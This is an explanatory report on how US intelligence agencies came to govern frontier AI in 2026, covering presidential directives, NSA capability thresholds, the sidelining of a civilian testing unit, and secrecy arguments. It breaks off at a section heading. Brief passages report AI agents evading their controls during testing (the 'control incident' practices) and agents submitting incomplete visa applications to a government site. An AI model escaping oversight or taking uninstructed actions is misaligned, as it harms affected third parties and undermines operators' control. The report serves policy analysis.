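# Intelligence agencies as de facto governors of frontier AI

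## What it means for an intelligence agency to govern AI

An intelligence agency is a government body that gathers information that others want to keep secret, works out what it means, and sometimes acts abroad in secret. The best-known American ones are the CIA, which runs spies, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, breaks into foreign computer systems and helps defend American ones. They and more than a dozen others make up the US intelligence community. The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) heads it and is the president's principal intelligence adviser.

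These agencies now help govern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, the NSA director decides whether a model has passed a classified threshold of hacking ability. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that in October Trump put Clayton, the DNI, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI), which is to coordinate the federal government's dealings with AI companies, consumers and others. Some strategists want states to go further and threaten to sabotage rivals' AI projects.

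For decades, the NSA helped decide which encryption products American companies could export, which is a partial precedent for an intelligence agency governing AI. But encryption is the NSA's specialty, whereas people also use general-purpose models for tutoring, programming and office work, so decisions about these models affect many more people who have never dealt with a spy agency.

### Collection, analysis and covert operations

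Collection means gathering raw material, such as an intercepted email, a satellite photograph or a report from an engineer the agency pays. Analysis turns that material into a judgment, usually a hedged one, such as "this company probably trained a model of roughly this ability last spring". By long convention, the analyst's job ends with delivering the judgment to presidents, ministers and generals, who can reject or ignore it.

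Covert operations differ from spying because the agency sets out to change something, for example by funding a political party, planting a story or breaking a machine. US law defines covert action as government activity to influence conditions abroad where the government intends to keep its own role hidden. A spy copying papers hopes that nobody will notice, whereas a saboteur may not mind if people see the damage, as long as nobody can prove who caused it.

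AI policy has started to blur the line between analysis and decision. When the NSA director finds that a model has crossed the hacking threshold, the finding is a familiar kind of analytic judgment about capability, but it also places the model in a regulated category. No policymaker has the chance to set the finding aside before it takes effect.

### Classification and need-to-know

Classified information is information that the state restricts by law or order to approved people because disclosure could harm national security. *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*, by the Congressional Research Service, explains that US presidents set most of the rules through executive orders, while Congress legislates on particular points. Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, sets three levels according to the harm that a leak could reasonably be expected to do. In the text published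 by the Information Security Oversight Office, "Confidential" means damage to national security, "Secret" means serious damage and "Top Secret" means exceptionally grave damage. The official who applies the label must be able to identify or describe the damage.

A security clearance is an official finding that a person may be trusted with information up to one of these levels. To see the information, the person must also need it to do their job, a requirement called need-to-know. Some material is also held in a compartment, which limits access to a separate list of people admitted for one source or programme.

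Suppose an engineer at a foreign AI company secretly sends the CIA internal test results. The CIA marks them Top Secret, because a leak could lead the company to the engineer, and puts the engineer's name in a compartment that thirty people can open. An analyst who follows the company can read the results, but they are attributed only to "a source with direct access", so she cannot ask whether the engineer has a grudge or a reason to exaggerate. An officer who buys trucks has the same Top Secret clearance but cannot see the results. A university scientist who could have told at a glance that the scores looked too good to be true cannot see them either.

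Whoever already holds classified information usually decides who else needs to know it. A US government briefing for people who sign the standard secrecy agreement, available from the document archive The Black Vault, makes the holder responsible for confirming the other person's identity, clearance and need-to-know before sharing anything. The IT Law Wiki lists former presidents and historical researchers among those for whom an agency can waive the need-to-know test, and legislators and judges get access by other routes. Under the ordinary rule, though, an agency has a large say in who is able to check its work.

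### What accountability requires

A narrow definition of "accountability" is more useful here than the common usage, which covers almost anything good about government. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a paper about the European Union, treats it as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, court, auditor or superior. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

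Scholars have disputed the last part, and some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens sided with those who require at least the possibility of consequences, because without it the actor is only providing information. His requirement is fairly easy to meet. The consequence can be a fine, a prosecution or a ruined reputation, and somebody other than the forum can impose it. For example, an ombudsman who cannot punish anyone may report to a parliament that can.

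Neither transparency nor consultation meets the definition of accountability, though people often take them for it. Publishing a document helps, but it gives no particular person the job of scrutinising it or the right to demand an answer. Consultation happens before a decision, whereas accountability applies to decisions already made.

Both distinctions apply to AI. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the White House completed its framework for reviewing frontier models in August 2026, went through the text with a group of large AI companies, and had still not published it on 10 September. The briefing was a consultation in which the companies could comment and perhaps get a line changed, but they are the ones under review, and no one has appointed them to judge the reviewers. Publishing the framework would have been an improvement,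 but it would not have settled who judges the reviewers either.

Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of a bill to put frontier AI under a civilian-led framework, wants oversight in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). Being able to question oversight matters more than being able to see it. A public threshold that nobody may question would not be accountable, but a secret one could still be if an inspector with the right clearance could demand the test results, disagree with the NSA director, and take the disagreement to someone with the power to overrule the director.

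Four questions follow from Bovens's definition, and one can put them to any decision an intelligence agency takes about AI.

- Who decided? There has to be an identifiable actor. This is harder than it sounds. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that various administration officials, and no single office, would run the model reviews, and when a group like that makes a mistake each member can point to the next.
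- Whom did they have to tell? The stress falls on "have to". A briefing that officials give because they feel like it is a favour, and they can stop giving it.
- Who could check the judgment? A forum needs clearance, the underlying material, and somebody able to tell a good hacking test from a bad one. A committee that has the first two and lacks the third will mostly nod.
- What followed if the judgment was wrong? It can be wrong in two directions. If the agency waves through a dangerous model, the public pays. If it flags a harmless one, the developer pays, and may never learn why.

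### When an agency counts as a de facto governor

A de facto governor is a body that in practice does at least one of three things, whether or not any law calls it a regulator. It may set thresholds by deciding the point at which a model counts as dangerous. It may control access by choosing who is allowed to use a model and when. Or it may decide on intervention, which means choosing whether to stop, delay or damage a project, at home or abroad.

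A reasonable test of whether a body governs AI in practice is whether others follow its decision because they would be worse off ignoring it. Three kinds of agency show how this test applies.

The first case is an agency that only advises. On 16 October 2026 the NSA, the civilian standards institute NIST and the cyber-defence agency CISA jointly published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent evades its controls during training or testing. They include strict limits on network access, ways to terminate an agent quickly, and independent outside auditors, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. A developer that ignores the list faces no penalty from the NSA, so on this evidence the NSA is not governing. But the three agencies also defined a "control incident", roughly a case where an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions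 that compromise its operator's controls. If Congress or an insurer later attaches a duty to that phrase, the agencies' definition will help determine when the duty applies.

It is harder to say whether the Super Intelligence Force governs AI. Formally, it is an advisory and coordinating body with 120 days to write a report, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. But CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that six companies met members of the administration's AI task force on 3 December and agreed to hire external auditors by the end of that month to monitor model safety. The accord behind the meeting is voluntary, so whether the Force governs depends on what happens to a company that misses the deadline.

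An agency that only buys AI models can influence developers without governing them. Three days after signing Executive Order 14409, Trump issued a memorandum directing the national security agencies to give their staff the most advanced models and to make sure that the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises both documents. A buyer with a large budget has influence, and suppliers will build to its specifications. But it is choosing only for itself, since a developer can turn down the contract and sell the same model to everybody else. Buying becomes governing when turning down the contract has consequences beyond losing it, for example if officials made accepting it a condition of selling to anyone.

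The most important case is the "voluntary" test that companies find hard to refuse. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed an export control order on Anthropic, which then withdrew its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. Less than two weeks later the White House asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed but wrote that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". According to an unnamed Bloomberg source cited in Investor.bg's *Администрацията на Тръмп е поискала от OpenAI да забави пускането*, he also told them to cooperate with officials' safety proposals even where the company disagreed.

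The White House controlled access there, and the order against Anthropic came from the Commerce Department. The episode is good evidence that a request can be enough to control access, but it provides no evidence that an intelligence agency had that control. It also doesn't show what the consequences of refusing would have been, because OpenAI did not refuse.

The NSA qualifies on the first function because the June order has its director determine which models cross the threshold. Sources disagree about how binding that determination is. The Next Web argued that classified benchmarks, undisclosed thresholds and a 30-day government preview amount to a gate that companies cannot publicly evaluate or challenge. Adam Thierer of the R Street think tank, whom Nolan quoted, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". The Congressional Research Service had nearly the opposite worry, that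 major developers might decline to take part and leave gaps. Both complaints could be true of different companies. A large developer that has just watched a competitor lose its best products will probably hand over its model. According to Axios, the framework excludes models that anyone can download. Many companies with less advanced systems also seem likely to fall outside it, so they may never be asked to take part.

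### Why spying stands in for inspection

States could in principle learn about each other's AI by agreement, as they have with nuclear weapons. The New START treaty of 2010 let the United States and Russia each conduct up to eighteen on-site inspections a year, in addition to photographing sites by satellite. This was workable because missiles are large and few enough to count.

Data centres are large enough for satellites to photograph, which helps analysts estimate their power supply. The photographs do not show whether the chips inside are training a new model or running an old one for paying customers. The finished model is a set of files that fits on a few hard drives, and the methods that made it good may exist mainly in the heads of a few dozen engineers. Test scores help only with models that a developer has chosen to show. Nolan said earlier governance proposals had overlooked companies'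 internal use of unreleased models, and linked the 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in part to an unreleased OpenAI model. Monitoring laboratories in San Francisco is already difficult for the US government, and monitoring those in Hangzhou is much harder.

No treaty gives one state the right to inspect another's AI laboratories. The auditors that American companies promised in December will work for the companies and share nothing with foreign governments. So a state that wants to know how far a rival's AI has advanced, and does not trust what the rival publishes, uses its spies to find out.

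The argument is weaker for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI release many of their models this way. Researchers can therefore measure these models' capabilities without a security clearance, and as Nolan noted, they have repeatedly come close to the American frontier. Espionage adds most to what is known about unreleased models, military projects and rival governments' plans.

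The most consequential evidence about a rival therefore reaches the government already classified, through the agencies that gathered it and will interpret it. For example, KUNR reported that in September 2026, before his new appointment, Clayton argued on television against a pause in AI development because other countries were continuing to develop the technology. He may well be right, and much of the support for the claim is public. But how fast those countries are continuing, and whether they would stop if the United States did, are questions for the agencies he now heads, and a viewer who doubted the answers had no way to ask for the evidence.

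## How US directives gave intelligence agencies a say over frontier models

Three presidential directives gave the intelligence agencies their present role in AI. Joe Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024, and Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 and National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 three days apart in June 2026. Congress did not vote on any of them. Such directives instruct officials, but they do not bind private companies without a statute behind them. A later president can also withdraw them with a signature, as Trump did with Biden's memorandum.

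### Biden's memorandum of October 2024

Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually called NSM-25, split the testing of frontier models between a civilian unit and the security agencies. The civilian work went to the AI Safety Institute, a small unit inside NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. Biden made it the government's main point of contact with AI developers and told it to lead voluntary, unclassified tests of new models before release. The tests were to cover hacking, biological and chemical weapons, a model's capacity to act on its own and, where appropriate, risks to privacy, free expression and equal treatment. The institute had 180 days to test at least two models.

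Most of the classified work went to the NSA and the Department of Energy, which maintains American nuclear weapons. The NSA had 120 days, until 21 February 2025, to develop the ability to test quickly and systematically whether a model could help someone mount cyberattacks. The Department of Energy had a similar task for nuclear and radiological threats. Classified tests can draw on the NSA's secret knowledge, such as an unrepaired flaw in a foreign army's network, while unclassified tests can involve university scientists and lead to a public report.

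Biden also required any agency that ran a safety test on a model to share the results with the civilian institute within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed. If an agency concluded that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute would tell the developer. Once a year the institute had to report to the president on what the tests had found, whether the developers' fixes had worked, and whether the testing methods were sound. The NSA's findings had no automatic consequences because there were no set thresholds or categories for models, so its role was in effect to test models and pass on the results.

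Secrecy rules could prevent institute staff without clearances from seeing the details of classified results, and developers could decline to take part in testing. NIST had separate agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their major new models. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements provided no public transparency about the testing and did not include other frontier companies.

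NSM-25 also had a classified annex, which the public text describes in one sentence. The annex covered further sensitive issues, "including" how to counter adversaries' use of AI where it endangered national security. Because "including" shows that the description is incomplete, the public could not tell whether the annex gave the NSA any task concerning American companies' models.

### The civilian unit loses ground

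On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump rescinded the 2023 executive order that had led to NSM-25. He left NSM-25 in force for another sixteen months. His commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it continued testing.

Anthropic's Mythos model then changed the politics. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, in April 2026 a preview version found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are unrepaired flaws that the software's makers don't know about, in the major operating systems and web browsers. By spring, officials were briefing Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a possible order about testing models before release. An early draft would have made the testing mandatory. In May, Trump rejected a later draft that gave the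 government 90 days of access to each model, and in June he signed one that gave it 30.

In April the White House asked CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign only days into the job, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would hand over new models for security tests before releasing them. Six days later the announcement was gone from the department's website. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* reports the deletion but found no clear reason for it. The Hindustan Times article, published in June, cites unnamed people familiar with the matter who said White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished the executive order.

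### One model's path through Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave the Treasury, the NSA, and the cyber-defence agency CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability and to design a voluntary framework with developers. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House had not published the finished framework and would not say who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The order is therefore the best public guide to how the process works.

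Suppose a developer is finishing a model that is good at breaking into computers and wants to give it to twenty partner companies on 15 October 2026. The dates are invented, but the 30-day limit comes from the order.

- On 1 September the developer asks the government whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model". It does not have to wait until the model is finished, because the framework is open to models still under development.
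- Over the next two weeks government testers put the model through the classified benchmark. They share their assessment with the developer "as appropriate", which leaves officials to decide how much it learns about its own product.
- On 14 September the NSA director decides that the model is over the line. Before doing so he has to consult the National Cyber Director (the president's adviser on cybersecurity), the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, as appropriate, others from the Defense Department.
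- On 15 September the developer opens the model to the government, under rules about confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The government can have access for up to 30 days.
- During those 30 days the developer and officials jointly choose the "trusted partners" who will have the model early. These might be banks, hospitals or power companies that need to repair their systems before attackers get hold of something similar.
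- On 15 October the partners receive the model. The order contains no further step before the developer releases it to everybody else.

The directive doesn't clearly say who designates a covered frontier model. In section 3(a), Trump tells the agencies to determine the threshold at which a model should become one, then gives "such a determination" to the NSA director. Read strictly, this means the director sets the threshold. A different clause covers the decision about a particular model, and there the developer engages "the Federal Government" to find out whether its model qualifies. In practice, the director will probably decide individual cases too, because the threshold is secret and the NSA is full of hacking experts. But an inspector who wants to know who signed off on a particular model should ask for the name rather than assume it was the director.

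The order required the agencies to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST, when they designed the process. But NIST, the parent of the civilian testing unit, is not on the list of people whom the NSA director must consult on the determination. The director can therefore reach a conclusion without consulting the civilian unit, which collected everyone's results under NSM-25.

The order counts the 30 days back from the day the developer plans to give the model to trusted partners, though news summaries tend to describe them as 30 days before release. The order doesn't limit how long the partner stage lasts, and it gives no procedure for settling disagreements between the developer and officials about when the wider public should have the model.

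The order also gives no procedure for handling a model that does alarmingly well on the hacking tests. The director can designate the model, which opens the way to government access and a joint choice of partners, but the order gives him no power to forbid its release and gives the developer no way to appeal the designation. On paper, a developer that dislikes the result can still release the model immediately.

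### The ban on licensing

The developer can do this because of Section 3(c), under which nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing an AI model. An early draft would have made testing mandatory, so the clause looks like a real concession, and companies can cite it when an official pressures them.

The protection is narrow, though, because the clause covers only powers that might come from section 3. It does not cover export-control law, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in the same month. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the resulting shutdown lasted nineteen days. Another clause, standard in executive orders, denies everyone a right to enforce the order in court, so a company could not sue under the order's 30-day limit if officials had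 pressed it into giving a 31st day of access.

De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, usefully distinguishes a governance process from a "reservation of discretion". A process has published thresholds, fixed time limits, outcomes that people can read and someone who answers for them. Discretion rests on relationships and often on politics. She accepts that security review before release is reasonable in principle. But she argues that in its first two months the system ran on government pressure, and on companies' likely calculation that resisting would hurt them more than complying. She cites the Anthropic shutdown, the two weeks in which OpenAI could offer GPT-5.6 only to approved organisations, and the unpublished criteria for approving them. These episodes happened, but her account of the companies' motives is an inference, though a plausible one.

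The NSA sets the threshold but only shares control over access, because under the order the developer and "the Federal Government" choose trusted partners together. The order does not specify which official's view prevails within the government, and it gives the NSA no power to intervene against a model.

### The memorandum that replaced Biden's

Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) three days after the executive order. Most of the memorandum concerns the government's own use of AI, but it also rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance". According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, the administration rescinded NSM-25 because it was out of date, burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single suppliers.

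The rescission also removed the written instructions that had put the civilian unit at the centre of testing, including the 30-day rule for sharing results and the yearly report on whether the tests were adequate. Biden had addressed NSM-25 to the commerce secretary, among others, but Trump did not address NSPM-11 to that office. He told the secretary of war (his administration's title for the defense secretary), acting through the NSA director, and the DNI to submit, by 3 October 2026, standard methods for testing AI in national security work. The president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director are the reviewers.

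Biden's NSM-25 had already left the testing of AI for the government's own national security use to the agencies that would use it, outside the civilian institute's remit, and nothing in NSPM-11 forbids CAISI from testing models. But Biden's design also had a civilian body lead the testing of models that everyone would use. That role disappeared, and neither of Trump's directives replaced it with anything similar.

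NSPM-11 also gives security officials a way to punish suppliers. Trump told the secretary of war and the DNI, each for their own systems, to end contracts as far as the law allows with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no company may be able, without the government's knowledge and approval, to switch off, degrade or materially change an AI system that soldiers depend on. Agency heads can waive the rule for up to a year at a time, and must report each waiver in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days. Those advisers are a forum in Bovens's terms, but they work for the same president as the agency heads, and the memorandum does not require anyone to tell Congress.

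The civil liberties clause similarly prohibits using AI for censorship and unlawful surveillance, and makes commanders and agency heads answerable for compliance. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) calls the language on constitutional rights "lip service". The criticism is fair to the extent that the people who must obey the rule are also responsible for detecting their own violations.

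Trump also ordered a classified annex to NSPM-11 within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. Biden's annex presumably lapsed along with NSM-25. The public description of the new annex is even less detailed than that of Biden's, and gives no examples of the "sensitive national security issues" it will address. No clause requires anyone to announce that the annex exists, so the public cannot learn from the memorandum whether officials met the deadline. Without requesting any secrets, a legislator can ask officials whether the annex exists, what date it bears, and whether it assigns any agency a task concerning American companies' models.

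### The civilian center stops publishing

In the week after the executive order, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while they implemented the order, according to the Hindustan Times. CAISI kept testing models internally and working with other agencies. Until then, it had been the main government body that tested models before release and published its findings.

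The article describes a turf fight. The order was a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had wanted security to count for more in evaluating models. Some officials were annoyed with Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI spoke up for CAISI in talks with the administration. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House on AI, worried that too much testing by any agency would slow companies down.

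All of this comes from unnamed people, so the claim about the instruction deserves some caution. In her quoted response, a White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross and called the president's AI agenda a "whole-of-government effort", but neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. The effect has better support. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research and that in August Congress had begun asking why.

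In June, the stated reason for the halt was that officials were still implementing the order. The White House says they finished the testing framework at the start of August, but the center was still silent three months later, so the pause is starting to look permanent.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although on paper the center is an independent division of the Commerce Department. Critics feared that political appointees might soften or bury its findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The director appointed after April's dismissal resigned after a few months, and the head of the center's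 parent institute is standing in. According to PBS News' version of the story, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), the center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

An informal reporting line makes a decision harder to check later. If the center's staff drop a critical paragraph after a phone call from the White House, a reviewer using the published organisation chart will go to the commerce secretary, who may know nothing about it.

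The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for records on the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration still declined to produce key documents, in a letter from the Office of the National Cyber Director. If the June reporting is right, the same office also helped silence the civilian testers whose replacement the framework governs.

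### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, AI companies and the operators of critical infrastructure (Fortune, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*). Its recommendations on overseeing AI are due on 1 February 2027.

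On television on 17 October, Clayton called the government "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). His priority is a system through which AI companies report incidents, and the task force is considering making reports mandatory. As an example of an incident, he cited Anthropic's AI agents submitting 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. He said the government immediately told Anthropic to help the affected bodies patch their systems and to prevent a repeat.

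The remarks that MeriTalk quotes don't include a legal basis for that instruction. There may have been none, and Anthropic might well have cooperated anyway, since a responsible company would help clean up. But the exchange resembles the White House's request to OpenAI about GPT-5.6, in that a senior official told a company what to do and the public learned of it afterwards from the official, in the version he preferred.

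Clayton holds an unusual combination of powers. As DNI he already tells the president what rivals are doing. Under NSPM-11 he also helps write the test methods for national security AI, must prioritise collection on foreign AI, and can end suppliers' contracts for intelligence systems. As head of the force he now recommends how the government should oversee the whole industry. In November the Justice Department added its own Super Intelligence Task Force to protect American AI from foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes Attorney General Todd Blanche saying that it would support the department's partnership with Clayton. Prosecutors and an intelligence chief have good reasons to share information about foreign thieves, but weaker reasons to share it about an American company that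 has merely annoyed the administration. The names of the two bodies don't make clear where one's job ends and the other's begins.

### The dispute over concentration

The main argument for giving security agencies this role is their competence. NSA staff work on both attack and defence, so they can tell a model that recites textbook attacks from one that would get through a real network's defences. The agency has secure buildings for running the tests, and it knows which foreign groups are looking for such tools and what they can already do without them. A university laboratory has none of this, and CAISI, with a budget of $10 million a year, has little of it. The Biden administration evidently agreed, since it gave the NSA the classified tests of models' hacking ability in 2024.

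Semafor's opinion column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the public overestimates what the testers could tell it. The column concedes that nobody would accept secret tests for medicines or cars, but it compares AI with the aeroplanes of the 1920s, when the knowledge that later made flying safe did not yet exist. On this view, nobody can certify a model as safe today, and most of the expertise sits in the companies. The framework actually gives the government early warning about hacking abilities, which officials would want to keep private anyway. The column also cites a Politico report that the vetting would cover only American developers' top products and exempt cheaper ones, which would make the NSA's domain smaller than the debate implies.

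If the government's main gain is a head start in offence and defence, the agency is partly examining the model as a prospective user. Critics object that the same agencies are tester, customer and gatekeeper at once. In the case of the imaginary developer, the NSA's testers might see its model find a flaw on 10 September in a router that millions of offices use.

As a tester, the NSA should tell the developer about the router flaw, and somebody should tell the router's manufacturer. As an agency that spies abroad, it might prefer that the flaw stay open for a while, because foreign ministries use the router too. It also has reason to want the developer's goodwill, because Trump has ordered the national security establishment to get the most advanced models quickly. The government it belongs to will also help choose which twenty companies receive the model first. A conscientious official could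 defend each choice, but the developer would have no way of knowing which of these roles the NSA was acting in when it decided.

The executive order partly addresses the router problem. Trump told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and industry to find software flaws, confirm them and coordinate repairs. If it works, flaws found in testing could be sent there instead of only being added to the NSA's own collection. But the order does not require anyone to pass on what the model tests reveal, and the Congressional Research Service noted in July that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse.

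Another worry is that the government could favour or punish particular companies. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that a government role in choosing early partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware, which quotes him, adds that this isn't hypothetical, because the Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation that bars defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which has therefore shown that it will use its buying power against an AI company. The case isn't evidence that anyone has skewed a hacking test for the same purpose, but if someone did, the developer would see only the result.

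Testers need access to the models, and perhaps to details of their design and training, and the Congressional Research Service warns that gathering this material in federal systems could attract attackers. This weakens the argument that intelligence agencies should do the testing because their facilities are secure. The NSA's buildings may be harder to break into than a company's, but the company keeps its copy, so the government's access adds a second place to attack.

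Officials could also misuse the models themselves. A covered frontier model is by definition unusually good at hacking. During the 30 days, a few government agencies have it while banks, newspapers and opposition politicians do not, and may not know it exists. The time limit and NSPM-11's prohibition on unlawful surveillance help, but both depend on people inside the agencies to apply them. But the developer's own staff have the model for longer and answer to fewer people, so if the worry is a small group having a powerful hacking tool, the company is at least as much of a concern.

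*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a paper from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposes ways to strengthen the executive order. It opposes accepting high-stakes results from AI on "institutional faith" alone, without verifiable evidence. Under that standard, someone outside the NSA would be able to rerun the test behind a designation and get the same result.

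The NSA's expertise is a good reason to have it test models. It is a much weaker reason to let the NSA decide what the tests mean, and almost no reason to give security officials a large say in which hospitals and banks get a model first. That choice depends on which institutions are most exposed and which the public most needs, and a health or banking regulator probably knows more about both. NSM-25 kept these jobs apart by having the security agencies run the classified tests and a civilian unit collect the results and deal with the companies.

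Going back to it would be difficult in practice, because a civilian unit can only question a classified result if it employs people who hold clearances and understand hacking. Such people are scarce and can earn far more at the companies they would be testing. According to De Mooy, a discussion draft in Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, would instead require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems. Independent auditors could help a good deal if Congress gets them clearances. Without clearances, they could examine the company's records of a test but not the NSA's.

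## Deciding what to keep secret, and the argument about tipping off rivals

The usual argument for keeping a hacking test secret is that publishing it would tip off a rival. Analysts can make the same argument about an estimate of a foreign company's progress, and planners can make it about a plan to sabotage that company. The argument is sometimes excellent, but it combines five claims, and the case for secrecy weakens or fails if any of them is false.

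1. Disclosure would tell the rival something it does not already know.
2. What the rival learns would help it, or make it hurry.
3. That harm outweighs the scrutiny that the public and its representatives lose.
4. The secret will hold.
5. Nothing narrower would serve, such as publishing later, blacking out parts, or explaining the matter in a closed hearing.

An inspector can put each claim to the official who classified something, and should expect a separate answer to each.

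### Whether the rival learns something new

In the autumn of 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite could slow neutrons well enough to sustain a chain reaction. His colleague Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish. A few months later the German physicist Walther Bothe got the same measurement wrong, and the German project turned to heavy water. Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Lock Down the Labs*, argues that Fermi's silence was crucial, because the Germans could have caught the mistake if he had published his figure. Some historians think German army officials knew that purer graphite would work but judged it too expensive, so the silence may have mattered less. Still, the case is a good example of a rival lacking information it needed.

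Silence can also tip off rivals. According to the Linda Hall Library, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov searched the journals in 1942 and noticed that nobody in Britain, America or Germany had published on fission for two years. He wrote to Stalin that these countries must be working on a bomb and that the Soviet Union needed its own programme. Aschenbrenner notes that the leading AI companies have also stopped publishing their advances, a change any foreign competitor can see.

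It is often harder to hide that something is possible than how it is done. The physicist Hans Bethe thought the basic idea of the atomic bomb involved no real secrets, whereas the hydrogen bomb did, according to a 2021 Secrecy News review of *Restricted Data*, Alex Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy. FAS's *Security Classification of Information* counts the explosion over Hiroshima as the first declassification of atomic information, because it showed everyone that a uranium bomb worked. Similarly, on a smaller scale, competitors learned from the news about Anthropic's Mythos that a model could find unknown software flaws in bulk, while the training methods stayed private.

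### Whether it helps the rival, or makes it hurry

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the strongest case that keeping technical secrets helps. Whoever copies a finished model gets the result of billions of dollars of work. He worries even more about the theft of training methods, which he thinks could be worth as much to China as a tenfold or greater increase in computing power. By comparison, he estimates that American chip export controls raise Chinese companies' computing costs perhaps threefold. These are his own estimates, but his argument holds even if they are inexact.

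He wants the country to guard these methods as it guards the blueprints of a bomber. But under Executive Order 13526, officials may classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. Since 1946 the law has treated information about the design of atomic weapons as secret no matter who came up with it. No such law covers AI, so the NSA can classify its own test of a model but not the developer's.

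*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) gives a reason to worry about leaks that doesn't depend on which country wins. Suppose a developer needs six months after finishing a very advanced system to make it controllable. A developer that is a year ahead can take that time, but if its rivals have the same code, a less careful one may overtake it. Openness about science and code therefore makes pausing harder.

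But Bostrom distinguishes between kinds of AI information. He thinks openness about safety techniques is good almost without qualification, so long as it doesn't reveal much else. Openness about capabilities helps societies prepare and helps governments see when to step in, but it might also intensify the race. He also thinks openness does less harm early on, because the information will spread anyway before the decisive stage. That argument for publishing methods is weaker now than it was in 2017.

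Secrecy can also make a rival hurry. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union that the bomb project existed, but not how to build a bomb. He expected a secret race if they did not, because the Soviets would find out anyway and conclude that their allies had meant to use the bomb against them. That September the two leaders rejected the idea and agreed to have Bohr's activities investigated. Stalin would probably have built a bomb whatever they told him, but his spies had already reported the project, so not telling him officially gained the Americans little.

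*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a similar worry about AI, that describing it as a national security contest helps bring the contest about. The objection applies to how officials talk about rivals in general, but it doesn't show that publishing a particular training method would be harmless.

### What the secrecy costs

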